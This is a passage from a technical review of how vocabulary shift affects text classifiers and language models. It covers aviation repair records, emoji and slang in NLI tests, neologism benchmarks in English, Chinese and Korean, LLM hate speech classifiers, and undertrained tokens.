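*Evaluating word representations in a technical language processing pipeline* reports that there is no standard method for judging word representations of technical text, so it makes sense to compare the masking result with other tests. In one, a BiLSTM with an embedding table built from the 4,633 training records alone scored 0.905, nearly as high as with Avi2Vec. These short workshop texts were almost as useful as a large collection of aviation documents. A second table, built from the same records with fastText, scored almost the same (0.906), even though fastText can build a vector for an unseen word from its spelling.

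A word-count classifier that used TF-IDF values and no embedding table scored 0.891, above the 0.861 of the neural network with a frozen, general GloVe table. The TF-IDF classifier learns its vocabulary from the repair records, so it has a column for any part number that is common enough in the training data. Words missing from the GloVe table probably contributed to the difference in scores, but the two classifiers differ in too many other ways to say how much.

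Specialised embedding tables don't always help. In the team's earlier cross-validation on safety reports collected by NASA, Avi2Vec had no clear advantage over GloVe. *Utility of General and Specific Word Embeddings for Classifying Translational Stages* (2017) found that a medical table helped little in sorting research papers, possibly because the general table already represented the important words well.

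Unknown words were also a poor predictor of which records the classifier got wrong. At least one word was missing from GloVe in 38.3% of the technician reports in the test set, but in only 21% of the 168 misclassified reports that GE engineers and an academic colleague reviewed. One possible reason is that longer reports are more likely to contain an unknown word but also give the classifier more information. The reviewers attributed 126 of the 168 errors to a conflict between the report and the parts transaction, and only 35 to the model. They could see the model's prediction while judging, which may have biased them in its favor. An earlier study of GE repair records, *Maintenance automation using deep learning methods* (Mayhew, Ihshaish and colleagues, 2023), had found that many misclassified texts lacked the relevant information.

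### Training on one account and reading another

All the GE classifiers were tested on the kind of text they were trained on, but a company might train a classifier on one kind of record and use it on another. Ihshaish and colleagues tested such a transfer on the NASA reports, where two people sometimes describe the same incident. They took six classifiers trained on the first person's accounts and ran them on the second person's accounts of 1,530 held-out incidents. Macro-F1 fell by between 0.165 and 0.187 for all six.

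The length of the second account mattered far more to the loss than new vocabulary did. The loss was about 0.55 when the second account had fewer than 25 words, and there was practically no loss when it had more than 150. In the 571 cases where the second account was at least 70% as long as the first, the average loss was 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero, so a different author's choice of words did little harm when the account was long enough.

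In another experiment, limited to incidents with two accounts, about half of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test text. Classifiers trained on first accounts averaged 0.819 on first accounts and 0.659 on second accounts, a drop of 0.160. Classifiers trained on second accounts reached only 0.736 on second accounts, so these were harder even without a mismatch. Training on first accounts instead of second accounts therefore lowered the score on second accounts by 0.077. This difference disappeared when the two accounts were of similar length, which suggests that the classifiers trained on first accounts had more trouble with very short texts than with unfamiliar words.

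### The choice of record

For the GE repairs, the choice of text mattered much more than the choice of embedding table. The team trained separate classifiers for each kind of text, and their scores are below.

| Text | Average length (characters) | Distinct words | Macro-F1, BiLSTM with Avi2Vec | Macro-F1, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's fault description | 50 | 2,850 | 0.327 | 0.362 |
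| Technician's report | 108 | 1,791 | 0.783 | 0.776 |
| Repair action | 215 | 1,403 | 0.910 | 0.891 |

The BiLSTM scored 0.456 higher with the technician's report than with the customer's description, a difference about 16 times the 0.028 attributed to the 75 words. Across all three texts, the difference was 0.583. The largest effect of any change to the model was 0.092, from processing words in order instead of averaging their vectors.

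The customers' descriptions probably score low mainly because customers write before anyone has diagnosed the fault. These descriptions contain the most distinct words despite being the shortest texts, but when Avi2Vec cut their unknown tokens by 47.2%, this went with an increase from only 0.307 to 0.348 in the earlier cross-validation. The 0.456 still can't be attributed to missing information alone, because the author, length, purpose and vocabulary of the text change at the same time.

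The choice of record made less difference on the NASA reports, where a BiLSTM scored only 0.015 higher with an analyst's summary than with the reporter's account. The gaps were larger in a third collection, of vehicle recalls filed with the US road safety regulator. There, the description of the defect gave scores 0.115 higher than the description of its consequences and 0.148 higher than the description of its remedy.

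The embedding table can also account for part of an apparent difference between records. The recall classifiers did better on consequences than on remedies when each used a table built from its own kind of text. The difference largely disappeared when the team built one table from all three kinds of text, and the remedy texts gained the most from the shared vocabulary.

When a unit arrives, a workshop that wants to predict which parts it needs has only the customer's description, so 0.327 is the relevant score, and a better embedding table won't raise it to 0.910. Similarly, if a language model looks up repair records to answer questions, a test that lets it read the repair action will overstate how well it can advise on a unit that nobody has repaired yet.

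## Emoji and slang in a sentence-comparison task

In the German newspaper comments and the GE repair records, missing words coincided with new topics, different authors or shorter texts, which makes the effect of the missing words hard to isolate. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) avoids this problem by altering only the words in a test set, using emoji, slang and filler words. Some of the new symbols became unknown tokens, some broke into fragments, and some reached the classifier intact but unfamiliar, so the experiment compares three outcomes on the same sentences. The paper is a single-author preprint, and several of its claims don't match its own figures.

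In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier compares two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or could be true or false (neutral). If the premise is "A man is running in the park", then "A man is outdoors" is an entailment, "The man is asleep" is a contradiction, and "The man is training for a race" is neutral. Developers use such classifiers to check whether a language model's answer follows from its source document.

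Aluguvelly trained two classifiers. ELECTRA-small has 14 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a WordPiece tokenizer with about 30,000 entries. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters and a byte-level tokenizer with about 50,000. Each learned the task from SNLI, a collection of 550,000 sentence pairs whose premises are image captions, and separately from MultiNLI, which has 393,000 pairs from ten kinds of text, including fiction, phone calls and government documents. The training pairs were ordinary edited English. Only the test pairs, almost 10,000 per collection, changed:

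- Slang: a fixed table turns "going to" into "gonna", "friend" into "homie", and so on, in both sentences.
- Emoji: pictures replace common nouns and verbs such as "man" and "running" in both sentences, on average 3.2 words per pair.
- Filler: one of nine expressions, such as "deadass" (seriously), "no cap" (no lie) or "tbh" (to be honest), follows the hypothesis.
- All three changes at once.

The accuracies, in percent, were:

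| Classifier and test set | Unaltered | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, SNLI | 89.07 | 87.97 | 80.93 | 80.19 | 75.88 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 93.12 | 92.80 | 85.12 | 89.77 | 82.14 |
| ELECTRA, MultiNLI | 81.51 | 80.83 | 80.97 | 75.54 | 76.11 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 90.55 | 90.06 | 89.80 | 87.57 | 87.99 |

Slang lowered scores by at most 1.1 points. Aluguvelly attributes this to the tokenizers' ability to represent the slang words, but they can also represent the fillers, which lowered ELECTRA's score on SNLI by 8.9 points. A better explanation may be that "gonna" functions the same way in a sentence as "going to", and that the table changes both sentences in the same way, so they still match. The slang table may also have altered fewer pairs than the other changes, but the preprint doesn't give the counts.

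### Unknown tokens and fragments

ELECTRA's tokenizer has no entries for most of these emoji and turns them into [UNK]. In the emoji version of SNLI, 93.6% of the pairs contained at least one [UNK], with an average of 2.9 per pair. The unaltered, slang and filler versions contained none. "A man is running" and "A woman is running" both become "A [UNK] is [UNK]", so a contradiction can turn into two identical sentences. The same kind of collision occurs with the part numbers in the repair records. ELECTRA can also misclassify entailments. In one pair, both sentences describe a [UNK] selling donuts to a customer, and ELECTRA answered "neutral", although the original hypothesis follows from the premise.

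The drop in accuracy is modest for so much missing text. ELECTRA was right on about 80% of the pairs with an [UNK], assuming its accuracy on the other pairs stayed at 89%. The remaining words are often enough to determine the answer, and SNLI also contains clues that let a model answer without comparing the sentences. Aluguvelly cites earlier work in which a classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 67% right, twice the rate of guessing.

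The errors also don't collapse towards "neutral", contrary to Aluguvelly's claim. If the three classes are equally common, ELECTRA answered "neutral" for about 34% of the emoji pairs, almost exactly the right share. Of its roughly 1,880 errors, 765 (41%) were wrong "neutral" answers, compared with 33% if errors were spread evenly. ELECTRA probably made some of those errors on the unaltered text too, but the preprint gives no breakdown of its errors there.

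RoBERTa's byte-level tokenizer splits emoji into fragments instead. The emoji raised its average number of pieces per word by 16.7%, from 1.153 to 1.346. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell by 8.0 points, almost the same as ELECTRA's 8.1, even though RoBERTa has 25 times as many parameters and its tokenizer loses none of the input.

The number of pieces poorly predicts the drop in score, though. Slang raised RoBERTa's pieces per word by 3.4% and lowered its score by 0.3 points, while fillers raised pieces per word by only 1.8% and lowered the score by 3.4 points. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, give better evidence on fragmentation, because they trained versions of BERT from scratch that differed only in their tokenizers. They tested these models on four tasks, two of them forms of NLI, with and without typing errors in the test text.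 The errors lowered average accuracy from 81.7% to 68.4% (13.3 points) with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, and from 78.5% to 71.6% (6.9 points) with only 500.

A tokenizer with 500 entries cuts most words into short pieces even when they are spelled correctly, so a typing error changes only a few of the pieces. With the larger vocabulary, a common word is a single piece, but a misspelling turns it into a sequence of pieces that is rare in the model's training data. The harm therefore seems to come more from the change in pieces than from their number. However, the small vocabulary scored 3.2 points lower on clean text.

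### Filler words

Both tokenizers can represent the fillers, but according to Aluguvelly none of the nine expressions occurs in either collection's training data. On SNLI, ELECTRA lost 8.9 points and RoBERTa lost 3.4. RoBERTa's general pretraining data may have contained more informal language, which would explain its smaller loss, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The errors here clearly lean toward "contradiction". With a filler at the end of the hypothesis, ELECTRA gave that answer for 14% of the entailment pairs and 17% of the neutral ones. If the classes are equally common, it gave that answer for about 41% of all pairs. The filler therefore had an effect similar to that of a negation.

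One of the fillers, "no cap", contains a negation. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) found, from an older NLI classifier's mistakes, that "no" and "not" pushed it towards "contradiction". But only about one pair in nine received "no cap". Even if it had turned all of those answers into "contradiction", it would account for at most about 7 of the 8.9 points. "Deadass", which contains no negation, caused the same error in an example that Aluguvelly gives. Accuracy figures for each filler would show how much "no cap" contributed.

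The experiment also lacks a control with familiar words. Naik and colleagues had already tested classifiers by adding "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Human annotators' answers on a sample still agreed with the original labels 91% of the time. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) reports that RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 90.0% to 64.3% in this test. The four familiar words caused a loss of 25.7 points, compared with 3.0 points from the slang fillers on the same collection.

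"And true is true" is an odd way to end a sentence, so the comparison isn't exact, but it does show that irrelevant words can greatly reduce performance even when they aren't new. Their position matters too. Aspillaga and colleagues also put the phrase at the end of the premise, five times in a row, and RoBERTa lost only 2.5 points. Aluguvelly added every filler to the hypothesis, where these classifiers are most sensitive, so part of the filler loss may have nothing to do with vocabulary. Repeating the test with a familiar filler such as "honestly" would help separate the effect of unfamiliar words from the effect of adding any words to the hypothesis.

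### Repairing the text or retraining the classifier

Aluguvelly tested two remedies. Text normalisation changes the input before it reaches the tokenizer: it turns emoji and slang back into standard words and deletes fillers. Training augmentation changes the classifier instead. It copies about half of the training pairs, applies one of the alterations to each copy, keeps the label, and trains on the originals and the copies together. The accuracies on SNLI, in percent, were:

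| Classifier and remedy | Unaltered | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, normalisation | 89.05 | 88.71 | 82.36 | 84.43 |
| ELECTRA, augmentation | 89.41 | 84.67 | 89.44 | 84.50 |
| ELECTRA, both | 89.24 | 88.96 | 89.26 | 88.93 |
| RoBERTa, normalisation | 92.97 | 92.70 | 90.63 | 91.02 |
| RoBERTa, augmentation | 92.94 | 92.74 | 92.91 | 92.78 |
| RoBERTa, both | 93.00 | 92.87 | 92.89 | 92.88 |

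For ELECTRA, normalisation removed nearly all of the emoji loss, because the tokenizer receives "man" instead of an emoji it can't represent. Augmentation removed less than half of the loss. The altered training pairs contain the same [UNK] token as the test pairs, so ELECTRA can learn how best to answer when words are missing, but it can't learn which words [UNK] replaced.

For RoBERTa, augmentation did as well as normalisation (92.74% and 92.70%). This contradicts Aluguvelly's statement that normalisation is better for emoji with both models, but it is consistent with how RoBERTa encodes emoji. Its fragments still identify the emoji, so training can give each sequence a meaning. Unknown tokens and fragments both lowered scores by about 8 points at first, but retraining could recover nearly all of that loss only where the encoding still identified the emoji.

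Retraining doesn't always work as well on fragments. Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, altered Wikipedia sentences in nine ways and trained BERT to fill in hidden words in them. When they replaced words with more specific words or with opposites, accuracy started near zero. It rose to 9.5% for specific words and 19.1% for opposites after training on a tenth of the sentences, and to 29.6% for both after all 26,415. When they swapped consonants, so that "boots" became "poodz", accuracy was 15.3% with the smaller amount of text and only 18.8% with ten times as much.

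The emoji table has only 60-odd groups of words, so RoBERTa saw each emoji many times in the roughly 275,000 added training pairs. A changed spelling rule, by contrast, produces new fragments for almost every word. Slang made up of a limited set of new words is probably more like the emoji, while creative misspelling is more like "poodz".

Augmentation also recovered all the accuracy lost to fillers, since ELECTRA had now seen many hypotheses that ended in "deadass" or "tbh" and kept their label. Deleting the fillers seems to have worked far less well, with an accuracy of 82.36%. The filter is supposed to have removed every filler, which would restore the original sentences and an accuracy of about 89%. Aluguvelly's explanation is that a list of known fillers can't cover new ones. That is a real weakness in use, but it can't explain this result, because the test contained no new fillers.

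The figure looks more like the result of a filter that worked on about a quarter of the pairs. Three of the four combinations of classifier and collection show a recovery close to that fraction. Whatever the cause, the experiment doesn't show that augmentation is better than deletion for known fillers. It also doesn't show that augmentation helps with unknown fillers, because the training and test pairs used the same nine expressions. Leaving a few fillers out of the training pairs would have tested this.

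With both remedies, ELECTRA rose from 75.88% to 88.93% on the version with all three changes and lost nothing on unaltered text. This makes sense for a tokenizer that produces [UNK], since normalisation keeps the emoji from being lost and augmentation helps the model handle the fillers. RoBERTa gained almost nothing from the combination, because augmentation alone had already brought it to 92.78%.

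But augmentation can fail outright. RoBERTa's first training run on augmented data ended at 33.82%, no better than guessing. It did better once Aluguvelly raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. A run for the combined remedy succeeded without this precaution, supposedly because normalisation had softened the training data. But the preprint defines normalisation as a step for test text only. If that is right, both runs had the same kind of training data, and the first run's failure may have been partly chance.

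### From altered test sets to real messages

The normalisation step reversed the table that had produced the emoji, an advantage no deployed system has. It still recovered the exact original word only 73% of the time, because "man", "boy" and "guy" could all become the same emoji. That ambiguity had little effect, since ELECTRA's accuracy after normalisation was only 0.4 points below its accuracy on unaltered text. A system without the table would have to guess what a runner emoji stands for, and would often choose a word other than "running".

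GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received the emoji without the table, and its accuracy on SNLI fell from 87.90% to 83.01%. Its training data probably included many emoji, so some of the difficulty may lie in the altered sentences themselves. Aluguvelly emphasises that ELECTRA with both remedies outperformed GPT-4o-mini on the version with all three changes (88.93% against 81.59%). But ELECTRA had trained on the same alterations and received repaired text, while GPT-4o-mini got neither task examples nor repairs. GPT-4o-mini was also old by April 2026, when the preprint appeared, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would perform.

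The emoji result also depends heavily on the dataset. On MultiNLI, emoji lowered ELECTRA's score by 0.5 points and RoBERTa's by 0.8. The emoji table contains mostly words common in image captions, so it probably changed fewer words in phone calls and government documents, but Aluguvelly reports tokenizer counts only for SNLI. Fillers lowered the MultiNLI scores more, by 6.0 and 3.0 points, because every hypothesis received one regardless of its subject.

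Real messages also contain fewer of these changes. Dey, Zhang and Stefanidis found emoji in 11.25% of 54,544 reviews of Instagram and WhatsApp (*Improving Sentiment Analysis of Mobile App Reviews through Emoji and Slang Normalization*). If emoji did as much harm per message in these reviews as in SNLI, a classifier would lose about 1 point overall. That estimate is probably too high, because people often add an emoji to a complete sentence instead of replacing a noun with it.

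Dey and colleagues trained BERT to sort the reviews into positive, neutral and negative. Converting emoji to words raised its accuracy from 77.05% to 77.84%. The baseline's training reviews contained emoji, as did its test reviews, so this comparison measures the benefit of normalisation without a vocabulary shift. Converting only slang raised accuracy more, to 78.22%, although only 0.29% of the reviews contained slang. At that rate, about 16 of the 5,455 test reviews would contain slang, but the improvement corresponds to about 64 more reviews classified correctly. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the slang in the test reviews, most likely variation between training runs. That variation could also explain the smaller gain from converting emoji.

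Normalisation can also fail before the lookup if another program has damaged the emoji. Shoeb and de Melo (2021), in *Assessing Emoji Use in Modern Text Processing Tools*, ran eight common tokenization tools on 100 real tweets. Several couldn't separate emoji written without spaces between them. Others split an emoji from its skin tone, or broke a family emoji into its members. Gensim, a widely used Python library, discarded every emoji along with the punctuation, so a conversion step placed after it would have no emoji to convert.

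## New words and untrained tokens inside large language models

Vocabulary shift also affects large language models, because people keep coining words after the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. This happens even though large models learn from far more text than most classifiers in the previous cases, which were small and learned from a narrow set of texts, and even though their tokenizers can usually spell out any string. The new words then reach the downstream generator, or a large model that an operator uses as the classifier.

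### One new word in a sentence

Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, collected 2,505 English neologisms, most of them from 2020 to 2023, and built a benchmark called NEO-BENCH from them. They distinguish three kinds:

- Lexical neologisms name a new concept, such as "long covid".
- Morphological neologisms combine parts of existing words, such as "doomscrolling", the habit of reading negative news online for too long.
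- Semantic neologisms are existing words with a new meaning, such as "ice" for a petrol or diesel car that occupies a charging space for electric cars.

A search for unfamiliar strings would miss every semantic neologism, because these are existing words with new meanings. Zheng and colleagues found some by looking for words whose Google search frequency had changed, but only 217 of their 2,505 neologisms are semantic.

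In their first test, which concerned generation, they took 100 real English sentences with one neologism each and made a second version of each sentence by replacing the neologism with a familiar word that fits the context. Five commercial systems (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Translate, Bing and DeepL) translated 34% to 47% of the original sentences into Chinese correctly, compared with 67% to 73% of the altered ones. On average, a single new word reduced the share of good translations by 43%. One system turned "doomscrolling through the fall of civilization" into a phrase about doom rolling in the decline of civilization. A Chinese reader who can't see the English sentence may not notice the error.

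The test isolates one word much better than a comparison of two time periods does, but the replacement is a common word, while the neologism is usually rare as well as new. The two words also don't mean quite the same thing, because a new word often has no exact synonym. A third version with a rare but old word would have separated the effects of newness and rarity. The systems did worse on more recent neologisms, which suggests that recency matters, but they also did worse on neologisms from before 2020 than on the familiar replacements.

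Testing whether a model can define a new word can't replace testing it on the task it will perform. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 translate 100 sentences, each containing a different new word. They also asked it to pick each word in a multiple-choice test, define it, and judge whether a human definition was correct. GPT-4 passed all three tests for 64 of the words, but translated only 34 of those 64 sentences well, along with 12 of the other 36.

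COMETKiwi, a model that rates translations without a human reference, ranked DeepL first and Bing fifth, while human judges ranked Bing first and DeepL fourth. Its scores for individual sentences with neologisms had a correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, compared with an average of 0.63 in a standard evaluation over five language pairs. The languages and texts differ between the two evaluations, so new words may not explain the whole gap. An operator who relies on such a score to catch bad translations would still miss many in sentences with neologisms.

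### Fragments and literal readings

A tokenizer usually splits a newly coined word into pieces, while an old word with a new meaning keeps its own entry in the vocabulary. The tokenizer of the language model LLaMA fragmented lexical neologisms the most, into pieces averaging 2.36 characters, compared with 2.98 for morphological neologisms and 3.24 for semantic ones.

Models did best on lexical neologisms, giving 8.8% more correct definitions and 21.5% more good translations for them than for the other two kinds. If fragmentation caused most of the harm, models should have done worst on these words. Popularity may explain part of this advantage, since many lexical neologisms name things that people discuss at length, such as COVID-19, while many morphological ones were too rare to have a search trend. Still, the result agrees with the emoji experiment, where the number of pieces also predicted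 the loss poorly.

Semantic neologisms had the lowest share of correct definitions and translations. The model has a well-trained vector for "ice", but it learned that vector mostly from sentences about frozen water. Without enough context, the model gives the most common meaning. The same can happen when a new expression consists of familiar words. When asked what an angel shot is, one model described a cocktail of whiskey and cream, but the phrase is a code that tells a bartender a customer feels unsafe.

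Such errors are also the hardest to detect from the model's own probabilities. Zheng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. They put each neologism into a passage, did the same with 5,000 common words, and ranked the resulting passages from most to least probable. On average, the neologisms ranked 463rd and their familiar substitutes ranked 45th. But semantic neologisms ranked 266 places higher than other neologisms, so the neologism passages that the models rated most probable led to the most errors.

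Hate speech contains many words that have gained a derogatory sense without losing a harmless one. To compile *HALTT*, Franzese and colleagues started from 21,263 candidate terms and kept 19 such words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". A classifier can represent all of these words. A list of banned words would either miss the insults or block harmless uses, such as "snowflake" in a weather report. *HALTT* is a word list, so it doesn't show how often classifiers make these errors.

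### Large models as hate speech classifiers

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models as hate speech classifiers without giving them any training examples from the test data. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, several sizes of the open model FLAN-T5, and two commercial moderation services. The first experiment used 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The researchers computed macro-F1 over hateful and harmless posts for each year, then averaged the yearly scores so that years with more posts didn't count for more.

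GPT-4o had the best average, 0.708, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.762 in 2017 to 0.603 in 2022. Most other models also became worse at classifying hateful posts and better at classifying harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older word associations, such as "gammon" as ham, and fail to recognise newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

The published scores suggest a simpler explanation for much of the decline, which is that hateful posts became a smaller share of the data. FLAN-T5-small had an F1 of zero for hateful posts every year, apparently because it labeled every post harmless. For such a classifier, the F1 for harmless posts depends only on their share p, with F1 = 2p/(1 + p). FLAN-T5-small's F1 for harmless posts was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%.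 A smaller share of hateful posts lowers a classifier's F1 for them even if its skill is unchanged, the same problem as in the German comments.

Given these shares, we can calculate from the other models' scores how many hateful posts they caught. In both years, the large version of the open model mT0, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues use as their example, caught about 49% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 44% of the harmless ones. Its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.505 to 0.381 only because the proportions of hateful and harmless posts had changed. GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, but the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. FLAN-T5-large did get worse, catching about 79% of hateful posts in the first year and 70% in the second. Some of the decline in the yearly experiment is therefore real, but label shift accounts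 for most of the change in GPT-4o's score, and none of the decline can be traced to particular words.

The second experiment is about vocabulary. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 pairs of Reddit sentences from NEO-BENCH, labelled them as hateful or not, and counted how often a model changed its answer when a neologism replaced the familiar word. They also counted how often the neologism made a model give something other than one of the two answers. Some results were:

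| Model | Answer changed (%) | Unusable answer (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 2.94 | – | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 9.44 | 0.00 | 0.664 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 15.96 | 0.88 | 0.474 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.93 | 0.88 | 0.489 |
| FLAN-Alpaca-large | 3.98 | 10.88 | 0.563 |
| FLAN-Alpaca-xl | 14.14 | 0.00 | 0.534 |
| Moderation API | 0.00 | – | 0.484 |

Six of the 20 models changed their answer on more than 10% of the pairs. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Perspective API, a commercial classifier built for toxic text, did better than GPT-4o on both measures. But a low rate of changes is only good if the model also detects hate speech. OpenAI's Moderation API never changed its answer because it gave the same one to every sentence.

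Calling every sentence harmless gives a macro-F1 of 0.484, so only about 6% of the sentences, or about 21 of the 341, were hateful. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its answer on about 51 pairs, so at least 30 of these must have been harmless sentences. The experiment shows that a new word can make a large model's classification unstable, but it has too few hateful sentences to show how often a new word makes a model miss hate speech. Some changes may also be legitimate, because the two words in a pair are not exact synonyms. Swapping one familiar word for another would have shown how many changes occur without any new word.

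Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested whether performance on static benchmarks, whose examples don't change over time, predicts these results. They ranked the models on four static hate speech collections and compared the rankings with those from their own experiments. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.28 and −0.15 for the yearly experiment and between −0.31 and 0.19 for the neologisms. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the negative values don't show that models that did better on static benchmarks did worse on changing language.

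The intervals limit how useful the static rankings could have been. For the yearly experiment, their upper ends lie between 0.11 and 0.24, below the static benchmarks' average correlation of 0.36 with one another. A model's rank on one static collection therefore predicted its rank on another static collection better than its rank on posts from several years. The evidence for this is moderate, because there were 20 models and the rankings partly reflect changing class proportions.

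### Newer models and newer words

The models tested in NEO-BENCH are now old, but newer models still have trouble with new words in three benchmarks from August to October 2026. These benchmarks mostly measure understanding, in Chinese and Korean, and their scores cannot be compared because the words, tasks and grading rules differ.

In *CNEO-BENCH*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 Chinese neologisms without any context. Kimi-K2.5 scored highest at 67.74%, followed by Kimi-K2-Instruct at 61.27% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 55.26%. GPT-5.1 scored 50.89%, and the open model Qwen3-32B 35.34%. GPT-5.1 trailed Kimi-K2.5 most on conventions found only in Chinese, such as splitting a character into its visual parts, scoring 21.74% against 82.61%, though this category has only 23 items. It was also far behind on the 192 abbreviations made from romanised initials, with 47.40%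 against 76.56%. The amount and kind of Chinese text in training therefore probably matter as well as its date.

GPT-5.1 correctly defined 54.94% of old words with new meanings when it was given only the word. It scored 96.46% when it saw four sentences and had to choose the one that used the word in its new sense. Context clearly helps, but a model can also pass the second test without knowing the new sense, because the other three sentences use the word in its standard sense and it only has to find the odd one out.

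Zhao and colleagues also asked models to restore the standard phrase behind a respelling. Kimi-K2.5 correctly described one respelled phrase as meaning "lose one's wits", but when asked for the original phrase, it gave the word for dementia. It failed to restore 27.9% of the sound-based respellings whose meaning it could describe. If an operator used a language model to normalise slang before classification, errors like this could change the text the classifier receives.

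*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean neologisms that appeared in online news from 2020 on. The models had to choose a word that fits a sentence, recover the source words of blends and abbreviations, assign words to categories, and write definitions. On most tasks, the average score was between 30 and 50 out of 100. The category task is the closest to text classification, although it sorts words rather than documents.

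Lee and colleagues caution that the cutoff can't be the only cause. Most of the models came out between 2024 and 2026, after many of the words had appeared, so low frequency in the training data is another likely cause. True neologisms were also rare among the unknown strings they collected. A search of the newspapers for words missing from a dictionary returned 1,627,371 candidates over five years, and only 1,269 passed filtering and expert review. Most of the others were fragments, misspellings or errors of the program that split the words.

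Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, addressed recency directly. They dated 4,271 Korean neologisms by their first known use and scored each of 21 models separately on words from before and after its training cutoff, or its release where the developer gives no cutoff. The models defined each word first alone and then with one real sentence that used it. In a third test, they chose the right word for a gap in a sentence from four options. The scores of six models, in percent, were:

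| Model (cutoff) | Word alone: before / after | With one sentence: before / after | Choice of four: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Oct. 2023) | 22.1 / 7.1 | 45.2 / 31.6 | 90.5 / 84.4 |
| GPT-5 (Sept. 2024) | 51.2 / 21.2 | 70.9 / 49.4 | 97.1 / 92.2 |
| EXAONE 4.5 33B (Dec. 2024) | 17.8 / 1.7 | 42.2 / 22.0 | 80.9 / 55.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Jan. 2025) | 64.9 / 25.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 | 98.3 / 94.6 |
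| Claude Sonnet 5 (Jan. 2026) | 40.8 / 11.2 | 62.2 / 41.8 | 92.8 / 86.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Feb. 2026) | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 | 97.8 / 100.0 |

Every model defined a smaller share of words from after its cutoff than from before it. The 13 proprietary models defined an average of 34.7% of the earlier words and 11.1% of the later ones. The eight open-weight models averaged 11.1% and 1.1%. The two sets contain different words, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap, but it appears in models with cutoffs ranging from 2021 to 2026.

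A later training cutoff did not by itself make a model better. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on words from before the cutoff, although its training data ends about a year earlier. Kim and colleagues examined five models more closely and found that the models could define only 13% to 30% of the words from the year of their own cutoff. A new word appears in few documents at first, so a model's vocabulary lags behind its cutoff date.

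These scores don't measure silent failure exactly, because Kim and colleagues count both refusals and false definitions as wrong. Only the false definitions, such as the invented cocktail, are silent, since a refusal alerts the user that the model can't define the word.

### How much a sentence of context recovers

With one usage sentence, the proprietary models' average accuracy at defining words from after the cutoff rose from 11.1% to 31.2%, which still left about two thirds of those words without a correct definition. The average was 83.3% when the models chose among four options. Even for words that a model couldn't define on its own, it chose correctly 85.9% of the time. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate whether a model has learned a word, because the model may only have ruled out the other three options.

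Zhao and colleagues report a stronger recovery. They selected 1,058 words that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define. After seeing a word used in one sentence, these models could define 37% to 50% of them, and after three sentences, 53% to 67%. In *KoAGE*, when a model couldn't define a word alone, seeing one sentence led to a correct definition for 25.8% of words from after the cutoff and 39.8% of words from before it.

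The two studies obtained their sentences differently, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues used sentences written by people. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write sentences from the correct definition and then checked them by hand, so the sentences may have contained more clues than an ordinary message. In deployment, the user's message would often be the only context, and it may be short or deliberately vague.

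A system could also look the word up. Neither study tested this, since the researchers supplied the sentences. Their results suggest that finding several good examples would help more than finding one, and finding a definition would presumably help most. But the system must first notice that it needs to search, which may be easy for a new spelling but harder for "ice" or "snowflake", because the model already has a meaning that seems to fit.

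A model can correctly form a new word from its parts even if it could not define that word. Kim and colleagues gave models the components of neologisms they had failed to define and asked them to form each word. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the exact Korean form for 63.1% of the neologisms it had been unable to define.

### Tokens in the vocabulary that training never reached

The reverse mismatch occurs when a token has its own vocabulary entry but rarely or never appears in the model's training data. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a different and smaller collection of text. A username that occurs thousands of times in that collection can get its own entry. If the developers then leave the pages containing that username out of the training data, the model never learns how to use the token.

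When a user types the string for an undertrained token, the tokenizer returns one familiar-looking token rather than an unknown token or several fragments, so the OOV rate is zero. But the model receives a vector that training has barely adjusted or has only pushed towards zero. The word "corona" may have been in a similar position in the German comment classifier.

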